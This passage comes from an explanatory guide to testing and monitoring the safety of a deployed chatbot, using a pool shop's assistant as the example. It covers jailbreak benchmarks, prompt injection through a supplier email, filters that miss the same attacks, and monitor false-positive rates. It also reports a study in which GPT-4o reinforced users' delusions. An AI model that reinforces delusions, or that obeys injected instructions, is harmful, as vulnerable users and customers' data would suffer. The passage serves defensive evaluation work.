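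Another experiment, reported in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 through the API and in ChatGPT. A third model, Kimi K2, played a user drawn to conspiracies or delusions in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Half ran through the API and half in ChatGPT, where research assistants pasted in every message by hand. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, through the API as in ChatGPT. It referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT. GPT-5 showed slightly less harmful behaviour through the API.

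Neither team could confirm that the chat and API versions had exactly the same weights. Whatever the cause of any difference in behaviour, good behaviour in ChatGPT doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a companion chatbot such as Wren, even if OpenAI gives the models behind them the same name.

ChatGPT and the API clearly differ in some features. For example, ChatGPT's Health feature turns on automatically when ChatGPT detects a personal health question, and it can use medical records that the user has connected. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) warns that researchers often generalise from the chatbot or the API as if they were one system.

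### How AILuminate separates models from systems

AILuminate is a public safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI. It reports results for bare models and complete systems separately. MLCommons defines a bare model as one with no external guardrails or other moderation filtering its prompts or responses. A complete system's results can include the effect of such filters.

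The method is the same for both. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the testers send a set of prompts and record the responses, and a group of evaluator models classifies each response as following or breaking the benchmark's rules. The share of responses that break the rules determines a grade of Poor, Fair, Good, Very Good or Excellent, overall and for each type of hazard.

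In the French results, the bare models Gemma 2 9b and Phi 3.5 Mini are both graded Good. A developer who adds a filter to Gemma can't claim that grade for the combination, because it may block more harmful answers and also more harmless ones. The grades are mostly relative to the safety of two reference systems, so a developer can't convert "Good" into a number of bad answers per thousand customers.

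Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned grades of Good or Very Good in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft version of a separate test, no system earned Excellent and three earned Very Good. MLCommons withheld the systems' names, so the results describe the industry as a whole but don't help a developer choose a supplier.

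By mid-2026, MLCommons offered the main benchmark in English and French, with Chinese and Hindi in development. The large gap between English and Spanish in the election test is a good reason not to assume that a grade in one language applies to another. AILuminate also can't test the shop's refund policy or its advice on acid, so a good grade is best treated as a reason to shortlist a model.

### A test for the pool shop

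The shop should start with the people who use its assistant, including a customer in a hurry with two chemicals in the garage, a child on a parent's account, someone trying to get an undeserved refund, and a supplier whose email contains hidden instructions. For each, the shop should write down what could go wrong, how serious it would be, and what a good answer looks like. Real chats with the personal details removed are the best source of test questions, because customers misspell product names and leave out facts that a tester would include.

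The shop also needs to decide who grades the answers. Wang and colleagues used automated grading for questions with definite answers, and their own check of 1,280 items agreed with it 98.7% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues asked people to grade behaviour such as flattery, and two people's scores for the same turn correlated at only 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. The shop can therefore automate much of the grading for refund amounts, but two people should read any answer to a customer in distress and discuss any disagreements.

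Every result needs two labels, one for whether the request was harmless and one for what happened. Suppose the shop runs 500 tests on an assistant with a fallback model.

| What happened | 400 harmless questions | 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answer from the main model | 367 | 20 |
| Harmful answer from the main model | 8 | 6 |
| Refusal by the model | 11 | 51 |
| Classifier block, no answer | 4 | 18 |
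| Classifier block, acceptable fallback answer | 9 | 4 |
| Classifier block, harmful fallback answer | 1 | 1 |

Honest customers got nine harmful answers and attackers got seven. The classifier wrongly blocked 14 harmless questions, a false positive rate of 3.5%, but the fallback model gave an acceptable answer to nine of them. Another 11 customers got nothing useful because the model itself refused.

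The shop then has to adjust for how often each situation occurs. Attackers succeeded in 7% of tests, and honest customers got harmful answers in 2.25%. If the shop got 10,000 messages a day, of which ten were attacks and 100 were honest questions as risky as the ones in the test, honest customers would get about two harmful answers a day and attackers fewer than one. In this case, better advice about chemicals would prevent more harmful answers than a better jailbreak filter.

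For each test, the shop should save the date, the full request and response, the version of its instructions, the filter settings, whether search was on and which model answered. The model that answered may not be the one requested, so the shop should read the record of attempts that comes with each response. Anthropic warns that when a conversation stays on the fallback model, the text of later answers doesn't show the switch. If a switch happens partway through a streamed answer, the start of the response still shows the original model's name. The shop shouldn't sort blocks by Anthropic's written explanation, because the wording can change.

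The shop should also repeat each question several times, because answers vary, and make some tests as long as a real conversation.

### Two filters that miss the same attacks

Suppose the shop uses two filters, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of getting past both is

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

or 1%. Of 1,000 attacks, 100 would beat the first filter and ten of those would beat the second.

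Attacks that fool one filter often fool another, however, because both may have learned from similar examples. If half of the attacks that beat the first filter also beat the second, the calculation becomes

0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05

and 50 attacks get through, five times as many. The second filter can still have a 10% miss rate overall. It would miss 50 of the 100 attacks that beat the first filter and 50 of the 900 that the first one stopped. Tests of each filter on its own can't tell these two situations apart, so the shop has to run the same attacks through the whole system. The pass rate reported by Xin and colleagues, for example, was about twice what independent checks would have produced.

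A different kind of safeguard, such as a limit on which orders the assistant can open, may help more than a second filter. The limit doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so clever wording is unlikely to defeat it.

### What a perfect test score leaves open

Now suppose the shop runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of that result would be

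(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the shop can rule out rates much above 0.1% but not 0.1% itself. At that rate, a million similar conversations would contain about 1,000 failures. For a shop with 10,000 conversations a day, it would mean about ten a day.

After n tests without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/n. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000, the shop would need about 300,000 clean tests. It could run that many if software checks the refund amounts, but not if a person has to read each result.

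The tests also have to be independent and resemble real use. Running 300 questions ten times each gives 3,000 results, but it shows little about a 301st question. The calculation also doesn't cover an attacker who studies the assistant and searches for the one wording that works.

### Finding one harmful conversation in 10,000

Since testing can't rule out rare failures, the shop may also want to monitor live conversations. Suppose one in 10,000 is harmful, and the shop's monitor catches 78% of harmful conversations with a 1% false positive rate. Claude's self-assessment had those rates on Fable 5 when compared with a stronger classifier.

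A million conversations would contain 100 harmful ones, and the monitor would catch 78. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999 harmless conversations. The share of flags that are correct is

78 / (78 + 9,999) ≈ 0.8%

so staff would read about 129 flagged conversations for every harmful one they found. At a minute each, the whole pile would take 168 hours.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Showing a crisis line to 129 people to reach one who needs it does little harm, but closing 129 accounts to stop one abuser would be indefensible.

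A second check can reduce the number of flagged conversations that staff must read. If it kept 90% of the correct flags and removed 99% of the false ones, staff would have about 170 conversations to read, 70 of them harmful. But a second check may react to the same alarming words as the first, just as two filters may miss the same attacks. The shop should therefore measure how well the second check works on conversations that the first monitor has already flagged.

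### When a hosted model changes between tests

Test results for a hosted model can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing. Kirgis and colleagues tested one API endpoint twice, two months apart, and its behaviour completely reversed. The endpoints they used are meant to follow the current ChatGPT model, so some change was to be expected. They ran only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, so chance may also have contributed to the reversal. Even so, a company that had approved Wren on the earlier result would have had no reason to think it needed to retest.

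Longer records also show gradual change. Kulp (2025) describes how MIT researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily in 2024 and collected more than 16 million answers. The traits that the answers associated with each candidate shifted during the campaign. The shift alone doesn't reveal its cause, but it does mean that a test run on one day can poorly represent a whole election season.

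A developer can avoid some changes by choosing a model name that includes a date. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the API name for GPT-5.4 ended in a date in March 2026, while the name for GPT-5.3 ended in "latest". A dated name should keep pointing to the same model until the provider retires it. But the provider can still change the classifiers around the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology filter.

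The shop can watch for the remaining changes by running the same 200 questions every week. If the assistant normally fails 2% of them, a typical week has about four failures. Ten or more would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so ten is a sensible threshold for investigating. Over a year of weekly tests, though, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as one in three, so the shop should rerun the questions before it blames the provider.

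It should also repeat the full test whenever it changes the model, the instructions, a filter setting, a tool or the company it buys from. The weekly questions are only a warning system, and a change could make the assistant worse at something they don't cover.

### What providers let testers do

MLCommons lists three models that qualified for AILuminate but don't appear in its results because their makers either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave them out. The three are a Grok 3 preview from xAI, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS and a version of Llama 3.3 from Nvidia. Their absence isn't evidence that they are safe or unsafe.

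A developer who wants to test its own product usually has a different problem, because a safety test looks like abuse. If the pool shop sends 100 requests for chemical weapons, even from a separate project within its account, OpenAI may cut off the shop's live assistant. The shop should get written permission first, or leave weapons tests to specialists and focus its own tests on refunds and pool chemicals.

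Automated tests of consumer chatbots also face limits. Wang and colleagues sent no more than 150 questions every three hours and paused for two hours whenever a provider slowed them down, partly to avoid triggering bot detection. They released their testing tool, but anyone who uses it should check the chatbot's terms first.

Testers with special access may have to accept further conditions. After security incidents in outside organisations' test environments, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to safe practices, as described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The pool shop should take a simpler precaution and test the assistant on a copy of its order database with invented customers, using a mail system that can't send anything outside the shop. A successful attack on the live system would expose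 real people's addresses.
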